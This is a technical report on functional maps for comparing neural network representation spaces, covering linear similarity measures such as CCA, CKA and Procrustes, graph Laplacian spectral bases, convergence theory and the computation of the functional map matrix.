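# Functional maps between neural representation spaces

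## Representation spaces and the linear ways of comparing them

A functional map is a small matrix that converts functions on one space into functions on another. Researchers in 3D geometry introduced it in 2012 for matching shapes, and since 2024 a few groups have applied it to neural networks. In this setting, the two spaces hold the activations of two layers or of two separately trained models, and a function might be a class label or the strength of some concept in each input. These groups want to learn whether two networks organise the same inputs in the same way, and to transfer information from one network to the other. Simpler tools, most of them based on ordinary linear algebra, already do both, so the case for functional maps depends on whether they detect shared structure that the linear tools miss.

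### Activations as a matrix

When a network processes n inputs, say a thousand photographs, a given layer outputs a list of p numbers for each input, one per neuron. These lists form the rows of a matrix X with n rows and p columns. Row i is the point that represents input i in the layer's representation space, and column j holds the response of neuron j to every input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) use this definition in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, and flatten the output of layers that produce grids instead of lists. Passing the same n inputs through another layer or another model gives a second matrix Y with n rows and q columns.

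The rows of X and Y correspond, because row 17 of each comes from the same photograph, but the columns do not. Training does not assign a particular feature to neuron 5, so two networks that had learned exactly the same features could still hold them in a different order. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) points out that plugging the activations of one such network straight into the other would not work. The number of columns may also differ. *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) compares a model that outputs 768 numbers per image with one that outputs 384 per caption.

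Neurons can be linearly mixed, as well as reordered, without changing the network's output. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where W is its weight matrix, β a constant and σ a fixed nonlinearity. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, observe that replacing X by XA and W by A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, gives the same output. Each new neuron is a linear combination of the old ones. Maiorca (2026), in the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, separates such effects of architecture and initialisation from the relations between inputs that the data and the task impose on any successful model. A useful comparison has to ignore these effects and preserve the relations.

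Which changes of coordinates count as accidents is a choice. A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying it to X or to Y leaves the score unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds that matter in practice:

- permutations, which reorder the neurons;
- orthogonal transformations, which are rotations and reflections and include permutations;
- isotropic scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same positive number;
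- translations, which add the same vector to every point;
- invertible linear transformations, which may stretch and shear, and include rotations and scaling;
- affine transformations, which combine an invertible linear transformation with a translation.

More invariance is not always better, because a measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by a transformation it is invariant to. When the axes have fixed meanings, as in word embeddings built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright", even a rotation makes the axes lose those meanings, and a rotation-invariant measure cannot detect the loss.

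### Canonical correlation and kernel alignment

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the n inputs. That correlation is ρ₁. The procedure then repeats, with each new sum uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same matrix, until it has p correlations (taking p as the smaller width). A common summary is the mean of their squares. If every column of X and Y has mean zero, then

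$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2=\frac{\|Q_Y^{\top}Q_X\|_F^2}{p}.$$

Here the columns of Q_X are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of X, Q_Y does the same for Y, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The right-hand form depends only on the two column spans. Multiplying X by an invertible matrix mixes its columns but does not change their span, so the score stays the same. Subtracting the means removes the effect of translations, so CCA is invariant to every invertible affine transformation.

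Kornblith and colleagues think invariance to all invertible linear transformations is too much. They prove that any measure with this invariance gives the same result for all full-rank representations that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With n inputs, such a representation has n independent columns, which span the whole n-dimensional space whatever the layer has learned. Some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has examples. They also argue that gradient descent makes its fastest progress along the directions in which the data vary most, so the relative size of directions in a representation is information, which CCA discards. A variant called SVCCA first drops the low-variance directions and then runs CCA on the rest. As *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes, this loses some invariance, because a general linear transformation can change which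 directions are dropped.

The alternative that Kornblith and colleagues proposed, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares relations between inputs. In its linear form it starts from XXᵀ, an n-by-n table whose entry (i, j) is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. The table YYᵀ covers the same pairs of inputs and has the same size, however wide the two layers are. Linear CKA treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

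$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F\,\|YY^{\top}\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. A rotation Q does not change the score, because XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ, and neither does a common scale factor, which cancels between numerator and denominator. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) writes out both invariances. Centring the columns again removes translations. Stretching the axes unequally does change the score.

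CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between the principal directions of X and those of Y, but CCA weights every pair equally, whereas CKA weights each pair by the variance along the two directions. This weighting helps if the directions with more variance are also the more important ones. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists changes that alter the raw CKA score, including scaling features unequally, duplicating them and adding redundant ones. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding a thousand random coordinates to a representation, which lowers its CKA with the original even though all the useful information is still there.

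In an example worked out for this report, X has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and Y is the same except that the second neuron's output is ten times larger. The mean squared CCA is 1 because the neurons in X and Y span the same space, while linear CKA is 101/(√2 · √10,001), or about 0.71.

### Procrustes alignment, stitching and relative representations

CCA and CKA are mostly used for their scores. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment gives a transformation as well, the rotation or reflection Q that brings X as close to Y as possible:

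$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F=\left(\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^{\top}Y\|_*\right)^{1/2},$$

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the best Q is UVᵀ. One can fit Q on a few *anchors*, pairs of points known to correspond, and then apply it to every other point. The minimisation needs X and Y to have the same width, though the right-hand expression, as Klabunde and colleagues note, still makes sense when they do not.

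The Procrustes distance is unchanged by rotations and reflections of either matrix. Translation and rescaling alter it, so users often centre both matrices and scale them to the same norm first. No rotation can undo the tenfold stretch in the two-neuron example, so the distance is 9 if the columns of X have length 1. Published values are not always directly comparable, because Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, use "Procrustes distance" for the square of this distance.

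Stitching asks a more practical question, whether one network can run on another's activations. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the idea in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). The experimenter freezes both networks, cuts each at a chosen layer, and fits a simple layer s that joins the front of one to the back of the other. Bansal and colleagues measure the outcome as a penalty:

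$$\text{penalty}=\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L\left(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r\right)-\mathcal L(A).$$

In this formula, r is the front part of the source network, A is the receiving network, A_{>ℓ} is its layers after layer ℓ, and 𝓛 is the error on the task. The family 𝒮 of permitted stitching layers determines the invariance. If 𝒮 contains only permutations, reordering the source neurons doesn't affect the penalty, but any other change may increase it. If 𝒮 contains all affine maps, no invertible affine change to the source activations affects the penalty, because s can begin by undoing it. 𝒮 must still be simple, since a powerful enough s could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues value stitching because it measures the penalty in accuracy (3% is a loss of three percentage points) and because it is asymmetric, so r may work in place of another representation even when the reverse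 fails.

A second way to fit s, which Balogh and Jelasity call direct matching, is to minimise the distance between the transformed source activations and the receiving network's own activations, without using the task. For an affine layer this is a least-squares problem. Invertible affine changes to X still don't affect the remaining error, but stretching Y can alter it. Balogh and Jelasity prefer direct matching as a measure of similarity because a layer trained only on the task can reach good accuracy by giving the receiver activations unlike any it normally produces.

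Relative representations need no fitting at all. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose m anchor inputs a₁, …, a_m and describe every point by its similarity to them. With cosine similarity, the new description of an activation vector x is

$$r(x)=\left(\cos(x,a_1),\ \ldots,\ \cos(x,a_m)\right),$$

where each aⱼ now stands for the activation of that anchor input in the same space as x. Doing this in both models with the same anchors yields two lists of length m that one can compare entry by entry. The inputs need not even be the same kind of thing, provided the anchors come in matched pairs, such as reviews in two languages. The method rests on the assumption that a new random seed or a different order of training data changes the space only in ways that preserve angles. Rotations, reflections and rescaling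 leave the description unchanged. A translation alters the angles, and here Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation steps in common networks to keep activations centred. Unequal stretching alters them too. In the two-neuron example, an input along the direction (1, 1) has cosine 0.71 with an anchor along (1, 0), and after the stretch the cosine is 0.10.

| Comparison | Rotation, reflection, reordering | Common rescaling | Translation | Any invertible linear change |
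|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Procrustes distance | unchanged | changes, unless both norms are fixed first | changes, unless centred first | changes |
| Affine stitching (changes to the source) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Relative representations (cosine) | unchanged | unchanged | changes, unless centred first | changes |

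### Curved sets of activations

All five comparisons use straight lines, angles and dot products in the full activation space. The *manifold hypothesis* suggests that these may not always be enough. A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up but may bend on a larger scale, like a curve or the surface of a ball. Klabunde and colleagues describe the hypothesis as the expectation that high-dimensional representations concentrate near a low-dimensional manifold. For example, photographs taken by a camera circling an object differ only in the camera's angle. A layer with 768 neurons would then place them near a closed curve and leave nearly all of its 768-dimensional space empty.

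Suppose one layer's activations form a flat strip and another's form the same strip rolled up like a carpet. Each input keeps its close neighbours, and distances along the strip are the same in both layers, but straight-line distances differ because points on adjacent turns of the roll are close together. No linear map can unroll the strip, so Procrustes alignment leaves a residue, and the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ differ for pairs far apart along the strip. CCA also fails to recover position along the strip, because that position is a weighted sum of neurons in the flat layer but not in the rolled one. A linear comparison could therefore show a large difference between the two layers even though they arrange their inputs identically along the strip.

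One remedy is to replace the dot product in CKA with a Gaussian kernel, a version Kornblith and colleagues also define. The kernel's bandwidth sets how much near pairs count relative to distant ones. Functional maps instead start from a nearest-neighbour graph, which joins only inputs whose activations are close, and use functions that vary slowly along that graph (the spectral basis). The flat strip and the rolled one have almost the same graph if the sample is dense enough that no edge jumps from one turn of the roll to the next.

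Real activation spaces may be less curved than this. *Latent Functional Maps* (Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) itself cites several studies in which a simple linear transformation was usually enough to map one network's space onto another's. A method built on curvature might therefore improve only slightly on linear maps, and how much it improves is an empirical question.

### From 3D shapes to neural networks

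Ovsjanikov and colleagues introduced functional maps in 2012 to match points between two 3D shapes, such as scans of the same person in two poses. Searching directly over pairings of points is hard, so they instead looked for the map that turns functions on the first shape into functions on the second. This map is linear even when the pairing of points is complicated, and a small matrix approximates it well if the two shapes differ by an *isometry*, a correspondence that preserves distances measured along the surface. Bending an arm, for example, changes many straight-line distances but few distances along the skin. Later work added constraints that make the matrix easier to estimate and procedures that refine it step by step.

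Functional maps were later applied to graphs, where a matrix called the Laplacian plays the same role as the operator used on shapes. Fumero and colleagues mention earlier work that used functional maps to match the nodes of two graphs, and other work that used them in graph learning. *Graph Alignment via Dual-Pass Spectral Encoding and Latent Space Communication* (2025) builds a functional map into a trainable model for matching graphs.

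Functional maps on graphs extend easily to neural networks, since any set of activations yields a nearest-neighbour graph. Fumero and colleagues introduced this extension in 2024 as the latent functional map. They proposed using it to measure the similarity of two spaces, find corresponding points, and transfer information between models. In 2026 Sarkar tried functional maps on a harder pairing, an image model (DINOv2) and a sentence model (MiniLM) that were trained independently, using a thousand captioned photographs as the common inputs. Sarkar believed that nobody had yet used functional maps to align neural representations, although Fumero and colleagues had published their work two years earlier.

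## Functions on a representation space and their spectral basis

A function on a representation space assigns one number to each of the n sampled inputs, so it is a list of n numbers. The class label "dog", for example, is the function that assigns 1 to every photograph of a dog and 0 to every other photograph. The strength of a concept is also a function. If a direction v in the activation space tracks how furry the subject of a photograph is, the dot product of v with each activation vector gives one number per photograph. Each neuron's column of X is a function too, and a single input can be represented by the function that is 1 on that input and 0 on all the others.

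Functions on a curved set are easier to handle than its points because adding two functions always gives another function, while adding two points usually gives one that lies off the set. Linear algebra therefore applies to the functions whatever shape the activations have. For instance, position along the rolled-up strip is a function on the sampled inputs.

When two layers process the same inputs, a function that assigns a number to each input is the same list of numbers in both. For example, a label that is 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else has the same values in an early layer and a late one, but the activations are arranged differently. The early layer may scatter dogs among cats and horses, while the late layer groups them together. Describing this difference requires measuring how much a function changes between nearby points, which requires a definition of "nearby".

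### From activations to a graph

Fumero and colleagues and Sarkar build the spectral basis in nearly the same way:

1. Choose a distance between activation vectors. Straight-line distance and the angle between the vectors are the usual options, and the choice affects which changes of coordinates alter the result.
2. Find the h nearest neighbours of every input. Join inputs i and j with an edge if either is among the other's neighbours.
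3. Give each edge a weight w_ij that is larger for closer pairs. Sarkar uses exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/σ²), where σ is the average distance from a point to its h-th neighbour. Pairs without an edge get weight 0, and the weights form an n-by-n matrix W.
4. Add up the weights at each node to get its degree d_i, and put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D. The normalised graph Laplacian is L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix.
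5. Compute the eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues. They form the columns of a matrix Φ, and they are the spectral basis.

The two papers use quite different settings. Fumero and colleagues (2024) typically use 3,000 inputs (2,000 in a test on word embeddings), 300 neighbours per input and the first 50 eigenvectors. They mostly measure distance by angle, and the whole computation takes at most two minutes. Sarkar (2026) uses 1,000 inputs, 15 neighbours and straight-line distance, and keeps 50 eigenvectors after dropping the first. A neighbourhood therefore covers 10% of the sample in most of Fumero and colleagues' experiments and 1.5% in Sarkar's.

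Neither setting is obviously right. CIFAR100, one of the datasets Fumero and colleagues used, has 100 classes. If 3,000 of its images are spread evenly over the classes, each class has 30, so at least 271 of an image's 300 neighbours belong to other classes. Unless the weights fall off steeply with distance, such a graph blurs fine distinctions, and on a tightly rolled strip some of its edges would connect one turn to the next. Using 15 neighbours keeps the edges short but makes the graph depend more on small errors in individual distances. Sarkar tried only one setting and lists this among the study's limitations.

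### Why small eigenvalues mean smooth functions

The reason is easiest to see without the normalisation, for the matrix D − W. For any function f,

$$f^{\top}(D-W)f=\sum_{\text{edges }(i,j)}w_{ij}\,(f_i-f_j)^2.$$

Each edge contributes its weight times the squared difference between the values at its two ends. A constant function has a score of zero. For the dog label, only edges between a dog and a non-dog contribute, so the score is the total weight of those edges. The label is smooth on a layer where dogs mostly have other dogs as neighbours, and rough on a layer that mixes them with other animals.

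An eigenvector φ satisfies (D − W)φ = λφ. If φ has length 1, multiplying both sides by φᵀ gives φᵀ(D − W)φ = λ, so the eigenvalue equals the eigenvector's sum of squared differences. The first eigenvector has the smallest sum of any function of length 1, and each later one has the smallest sum among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Sorting the eigenvectors by increasing eigenvalue therefore sorts them from smooth to rough, or from low to high frequency, like the harmonics of a string.

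Take four photographs from a camera moving past an object, and join each to the next with an edge of weight 1. The graph is a path of four nodes, and

$$D-W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues and eigenvectors are as follows.

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Sign changes along the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| 0.586 | (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653) | 1 |
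| 2 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| 3.414 | (0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271) | 3 |

The second eigenvector decreases from one end of the path to the other, so its values give the order of the photographs using only the edges. The decreases between neighboring photographs are 0.383, 0.541 and 0.383, and their squares sum to the eigenvalue, 0.586. Multiplying an eigenvector by −1 gives another eigenvector, so which end comes first is arbitrary.

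The normalised Laplacian measures smoothness slightly differently. Its sum uses the differences between f_i/√d_i and f_j/√d_j, so it is zero when f_i = √d_i rather than when f is constant. On the four-node path, the first eigenvector is (0.408, 0.577, 0.577, 0.408), and the eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. Velich, Piven and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Eigenstructures of Unstructured Data Manifolds*, point out that this first eigenvector encodes how densely the sample covers each region. Sarkar drops the first eigenvector on the grounds that it is constant, which is correct for D − W but holds for the normalised form only when all degrees are equal.

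### What convergence theorems guarantee

The graph depends on which inputs were sampled, but the basis should describe the manifold they come from. On a smooth manifold, the counterpart of the graph Laplacian is the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which the original functional maps used on 3D shapes. It ranks functions by the integral of their squared slope instead of a sum of squared differences. Belkin and Niyogi proposed in 2003 to use graph eigenvectors as coordinates for high-dimensional data. According to *Distributional Convergence of the Empirical Laplacians with Integral Kernels on Domains* (2025), they did so because the graph operator approximates the smooth one. Mathematicians have since worked out when the approximation holds.

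For nearest-neighbour graphs, Calder and García Trillos (2019), in *Improved spectral convergence rates for graph Laplacians on epsilon-graphs and k-NN graphs*, gave the first error rates. They assume that the inputs are independent draws from a compact, connected, smooth manifold of dimension m, and that the density ρ of the draws is smooth and nowhere zero. As n grows, the eigenvalues (up to a constant factor) and the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian then approach those of a weighted Laplace–Beltrami operator, whose measure of roughness is

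$$\int |\nabla f|^2\,\rho^{\,1-2/m}.$$

The number of neighbours h must grow faster than log n and more slowly than n. If h is also at least of order n^(4/(m+4)) (log n)^(m/(m+4)), the error is of order (h/n)^(1/m). The proof covers the unnormalised Laplacian with straight-line distance. Calder and García Trillos expected a similar analysis to work for other normalisations, and *First-order asymptotic expansions for spectral convergence of normalized graph Laplacians* (2026) treats the normalised case.

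Several of these conditions are harder to meet with high-dimensional activations, especially the one on sample size. *Minimax Rates for the Estimation of Eigenpairs of Weighted Laplace-Beltrami Operators* (García Trillos, Li and Venkatraman, 2025) proves that, with n inputs from an m-dimensional manifold, no method can have a worst-case error that shrinks faster than n^(−2/(m+4)), whether or not it uses a graph. Graph Laplacians reach this rate up to logarithmic factors under slightly stronger smoothness assumptions, so a better graph could improve the rate by at most those factors. At this rate, halving the error takes 8 times as many inputs on a two-dimensional manifold, 128 times as many in ten dimensions and about 4,000 times as many in twenty. A few thousand inputs may therefore be plenty for a surface but guarantee little for a twenty-dimensional manifold.

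Nobody knows the dimension m for a typical layer, either. Fumero and colleagues say they chose the number of neighbours from the bounds of Calder and García Trillos, using the width of the layer as an upper bound on m. This can make the minimum number of neighbours too low, because the minimum falls as the dimension rises. With 3,000 inputs, and leaving out an unknown constant, the formula gives about 416 neighbours for dimension 2, 44 for dimension 10 and 8 for dimension 768. Their usual 300 neighbours exceed the minimum for every dimension from 3 upwards. Sarkar's 15 neighbours among 1,000 inputs exceed it only if the dimension is above about 20, where the error term (h/n)^(1/m) is already over 0.8. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that either basis is accurate, but these figures do not show that either is wrong, since the constants are unknown and the theorems describe worst cases.

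The density appears in the limiting operator, so the basis reflects how often different kinds of input occur as well as the shape of the manifold. This is harmless if the correspondence between two layers is an isometry, because the same inputs then have the same density in both. But if one layer spreads out a group of inputs that the other packs together, the densities differ and so do the bases. Activations may also form separate clusters with almost nothing between them, which violates the assumption that the density never comes near zero. In the extreme case, the graph splits into disconnected pieces, and the eigenvalue 0 occurs once for each piece.

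Hub points are inputs that appear in the neighbour lists of many others. When two inputs are joined if either lists the other, a hub gets an edge from every input that lists it, so it can have far more than h edges. Those edges can link groups that are otherwise far apart and make functions that separate the groups look rougher than they should. Dividing by the square roots of the degrees weakens a hub's edges but doesn't remove them.

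Even a good approximation may not determine individual eigenvectors. In the bounds of Calder and García Trillos, the error in an eigenvector is inversely proportional to the gap between its eigenvalue and the nearest different one. When two eigenvalues are almost equal, a small change in the sample can rotate their eigenvectors into each other, though the space they span stays nearly the same. In Sarkar's image model, the 50 retained eigenvalues lie between 0.032 and 0.662, with an average spacing of 0.013. Matching eigenvectors one by one is therefore more fragile than comparing the whole span.

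### What truncation discards

A function f has coefficients a = Φᵀf in the spectral basis, and Φa is the closest approximation to f in the span of the k eigenvectors. The functional map C converts one space's coefficients into the other's, so it omits anything outside the two spans. Sarkar compares truncating the basis to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and removes fast variation.

On the four-node path, keeping only the first two eigenvectors of D − W loses much more of some labels than of others. The label (1, 1, 0, 0), which marks the first two photographs, becomes (1.10, 0.75, 0.25, −0.10). This approximation loses 15% of the label's variance but still separates the two halves. The label (1, 0, 1, 0), which marks the first and third photographs, becomes (0.75, 0.60, 0.40, 0.25). This loses 85% of the variance, and the third photograph now scores lower than the second, even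 though the third is marked and the second is not.

The same algebra limits how much of a function is lost by keeping only k eigenvectors. If the function's sum of squared differences is E, the discarded part has squared length at most E/λ_(k+1), where λ_(k+1) is the first eigenvalue left out. Velich and colleagues build on a theorem by Aflalo and colleagues, which shows that no other set of k perpendicular vectors has a smaller worst-case loss over functions with the same limit on E. The spectral basis is therefore the best choice in this worst-case sense for functions known only to be smooth on the graph. If a concept varies sharply between neighbours, the theorem is no reason to prefer this basis.

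Some of the functions in Sarkar's basis are about two-thirds as rough as random noise. The diagonal entries of the normalised Laplacian are all 1, so its n eigenvalues average 1, and a random-noise function of length 1 has an expected sum of 1. The 50th retained eigenvalue was about 0.66 in both models. Even with these rougher functions, the basis covers only 50 of the 1,000 available dimensions.

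Class labels are subject to a stricter limit. If c classes do not overlap, their label functions are perpendicular, so they span c dimensions. Any basis of 50 functions can retain at most a fraction 50/c of a label function's squared length, averaged over the classes. This limit is 50% for 100 classes, 25% for the 200 bird species in CUB, another dataset that Fumero and colleagues used, and 5% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet if the sample includes all of them. Fifty eigenvectors can separate broad groups of classes, but they cannot represent every fine class accurately at once.

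There is also a lower limit on k. *Distributional Convergence of the Empirical Laplacians* notes that representing a manifold accurately usually requires more eigenfunctions than the manifold has dimensions. Between these limits, researchers mostly choose k by trial. Fumero and colleagues varied k when matching words between two sets of word embeddings with five anchors. The score, which is 1 when the correct word always ranks first, rose steeply to over 0.6 once they used more than 25 eigenvectors. They consider choosing k without extensive experiments an open problem.

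Sarkar varied k from 10 to 100 for the image and sentence models, using 50 anchors. As k increased, the share of images whose correct caption ranked first rose from 0.7% to 3.3%, while the share of captions whose correct image ranked first fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. Chance is 0.1%. Sarkar concludes that the information these two models share is not mainly in the low frequencies, so truncation removes signal along with noise. The experiment only partly supports this, because a larger k also means estimating more entries of C from the same 50 anchors (10,000 entries at k = 100). The scores therefore reflect both the loss from truncation and the error in the map. Computing C from all 1,000 known pairs at each k could separate the two.

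### Learning the basis from the data

Velich and colleagues propose training a network to output the basis directly, without using the Laplacian. The network takes n points and produces K numbers for each, and QR factorisation then makes the K columns perpendicular and of length 1. Training generates random functions on the points, smooths them, and measures how well the first column reconstructs them, then the first two, and so on up to K. The loss is the average error over these K stages. A column that helps reconstruct many functions lowers the error at more stages if it comes early, so training moves the smoothest and most useful columns to the front. The squared entries of the first column serve as weights for the sampling density. The largest reconstruction error at each stage gives an estimate of the next eigenvalue, by the same relation between error and λ_(k+1).

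On 100 points along a line segment, the method recovered waves of increasing frequency, like the eigenvectors of a path graph. On nine 3D shapes, Velich and colleagues compared the learned functions with eigenfunctions of the Laplacian computed from the full surface mesh, which the network never received. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 for the first 10 functions and from 0.54 to 0.98 for the first 50, so the learned basis is most reliable at low frequencies.

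They also tried the method on image features from DINOv2, the image model in Sarkar's study, and from CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. Over 50 runs on random subsets of 1,500 images, coordinates in the learned basis grouped the images by class as well as or better than coordinates from several standard methods, including one that uses the eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian. This is encouraging for activation spaces, but a functional map needs the bases of two spaces to correspond, and good clusters in one space do not imply that they do.

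By default, the method still smooths its random functions along a nearest-neighbour graph, so the number of neighbours and the choice of distance influence the basis. Velich and colleagues say that they had to tune the method by hand for each shape to get the best approximation to the Laplacian, and that training takes a lot of computation. For now, the graph Laplacian is simpler, and both studies of functional maps between networks used it.

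### Graphs over tokens

Some interpretability research applies the same mathematics to a different graph. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models process sequences of numbers written as text. The graph's nodes are the tokens (the units of text that the model reads) of a single prompt. The weight of the edge between two tokens is the attention between them, averaged over both directions and over the layer's attention heads. The hidden states, which are the layer's activations for each token, serve as functions on this graph. In the main experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, constant and periodic sequences gave smoother hidden states than chaotic sequences, whose hidden states had more of their energy in high frequencies.

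Bao and colleagues obtain a new graph for every prompt and layer. Its nodes are tokens, and a function on it is smooth if it changes little between tokens that attend strongly to each other. A label such as "dog" applies to an entire input, so it would have the same value at every node. In a graph over inputs, by contrast, each node is a whole photograph or caption, and the activations determine the edges.

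## The functional map and how it is computed

Two layers have different spectral bases, so the same function has different coefficients in each, and the functional map C converts one set into the other. If we know which points in the two spaces correspond, we can compute C by multiplying matrices. C has to be estimated only when some or all of the pairs are unknown, and the estimate relies on assumptions about what the two spaces share.

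### From a pairing of points to a matrix

Suppose a one-to-one pairing T sends each sampled point of X to a point of Y. Any function f on X then has a counterpart on Y, whose value at T(i) is f(i). As a list of n numbers, the counterpart is f with its entries reordered, so it equals Pf for a permutation matrix P. The entry of P in row i and column j is 1 if T(j) = i, and 0 otherwise.

Reordering is linear:

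$$P(\alpha f+\beta g)=\alpha Pf+\beta Pg,$$

because adding two lists and then reordering the sum gives the same result as reordering first and then adding. This is true however complicated T may be as a map between activation spaces. For example, P takes every function on the flat strip to its counterpart on the rolled one, even though no linear map turns one set of activations into the other. Ovsjanikov, Ben-Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Maps*, prove the same for continuous shapes. They also show that the map on functions determines the pairing, since the function that is 1 on a single point goes to the function that is 1 on that point's partner.

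To get C, write f in the spectral basis of X as f = Φ_X a, where a holds the k coefficients. The counterpart on Y is PΦ_X a, and its coefficients in the basis of Y are Φ_YᵀPΦ_X a. The matrix in front of a is the functional map:

$$C=\Phi_Y^{\top}P\,\Phi_X.$$

The entry C_ij is the dot product of Y's i-th basis function with X's j-th basis function after reordering. Column j therefore contains the coefficients for building X's j-th basis function from Y's basis functions.

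If both networks process the same inputs in the same order, P is the identity matrix and C = Φ_YᵀΦ_X. Most comparisons of layers or models meet this condition, so they need no descriptors, optimisation or refinement.

The four photographs on a path give a small example. Suppose one layer arranges them in the order 1–2–3–4 and another in the order 1–3–2–4. With all four eigenvectors of D − W, and one choice of their signs,

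$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0.707&0&0.707\\0&0&1&0\\0&0.707&0&-0.707\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first layer's second eigenvector maps to a combination of the other layer's second and fourth eigenvectors. Each has a coefficient of magnitude 0.707 and so contributes half of the squared length. Keeping only two eigenvectors per layer leaves the top-left 2×2 block of the map, with 1 and 0.707 on the diagonal. This smaller map omits the fourth eigenvector, so it loses half of the second eigenvector's squared length.

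### What an isometry does to C

On a nearest-neighbour graph, a pairing acts as an isometry if it preserves every edge and its weight, so that W_Y = PW_XPᵀ. The degrees then match too, and the Laplacians satisfy

$$L_YP=PL_X.$$

This means that P *commutes* with the Laplacians: carrying a function across and then applying the Laplacian gives the same result as applying the Laplacian first. For an eigenvector φ_j of L_X with eigenvalue λ_j, it follows that

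$$L_Y(P\phi_j)=PL_X\phi_j=\lambda_j\,(P\phi_j).$$

So Pφ_j is an eigenvector of L_Y with the same eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues are distinct, L_Y has only two eigenvectors of length 1 for λ_j, and one is the negative of the other. Pφ_j must be one of them, so C is diagonal and its diagonal entries are 1 or −1. The signs are arbitrary because any eigenvector can be negated. If several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, C instead has a square block for them, which can be any rotation or reflection.

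The converse also holds when the two shapes have the same eigenvalues and none are repeated. *ZoomOut* (Melzi, Ren and colleagues, 2019) states that a pairing between such shapes is an isometry if and only if C, written in the complete basis, is diagonal and orthogonal.

Real data rarely give a diagonal matrix. Ovsjanikov and colleagues computed C from the known pairing between 3D models of a cat in different poses, each with 27,800 points. About 30 to 40 eigenfunctions were enough to recover the pairing almost exactly, and larger deformations needed more. They also plotted larger matrices, with about 300 eigenfunctions per cat. Over 94% of the entries were below 0.1 in size, but the large entries formed a funnel that widened towards high frequencies. Even mild departures from isometry quickly stopped C from being diagonal. Unlike older spectral methods, which matched eigenfunctions one by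 one, C can still describe the correspondence because it can map each eigenfunction to a mixture of several others.

The shape of C also changes when one space corresponds to only part of the other. Melzi and colleagues cite work by Rodolà and colleagues on matching a fragment of a surface to the whole, where the large entries of C lie along a slanted diagonal. The slope depends on the ratio of the two areas, because a small fragment has fewer slow functions than the whole surface. Something similar might happen if one model's sample contained only animals and the other's both animals and vehicles. Fumero and colleagues assume a full correspondence and leave partial ones to future work.

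### Orthogonality and area

A matrix C is orthogonal if CᵀC = I, meaning it preserves dot products between functions. On a surface, the dot product of two functions is the integral of their product, so the squared length of a function that is 1 on a region and 0 elsewhere is the region's area. Ovsjanikov and colleagues prove that C is orthogonal whenever the pairing preserves area (or volume, on a manifold of higher dimension). Preserving area is weaker than being an isometry. For example, stretching a rectangle to twice its length and half its width preserves the area of every region in it but changes most distances.

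Orthogonality requires even less when the space is a finite sample in which every input counts equally. The "area" of a group of inputs is then just their number, and every one-to-one pairing preserves it. With all n eigenvectors, Φ_YΦ_Yᵀ = I and Φ_XᵀΦ_X = I, so

$$C^{\top}C=\Phi_X^{\top}P^{\top}\Phi_Y\Phi_Y^{\top}P\,\Phi_X=\Phi_X^{\top}P^{\top}P\,\Phi_X=\Phi_X^{\top}\Phi_X=I.$$

The theorem of Ovsjanikov and colleagues also covers this case, so an orthogonal C in the complete basis is not evidence that two layers are alike. The 4-by-4 matrix for the photographs is orthogonal even though different photographs are neighbours in the two layers, and a random pairing would also give an orthogonal matrix.

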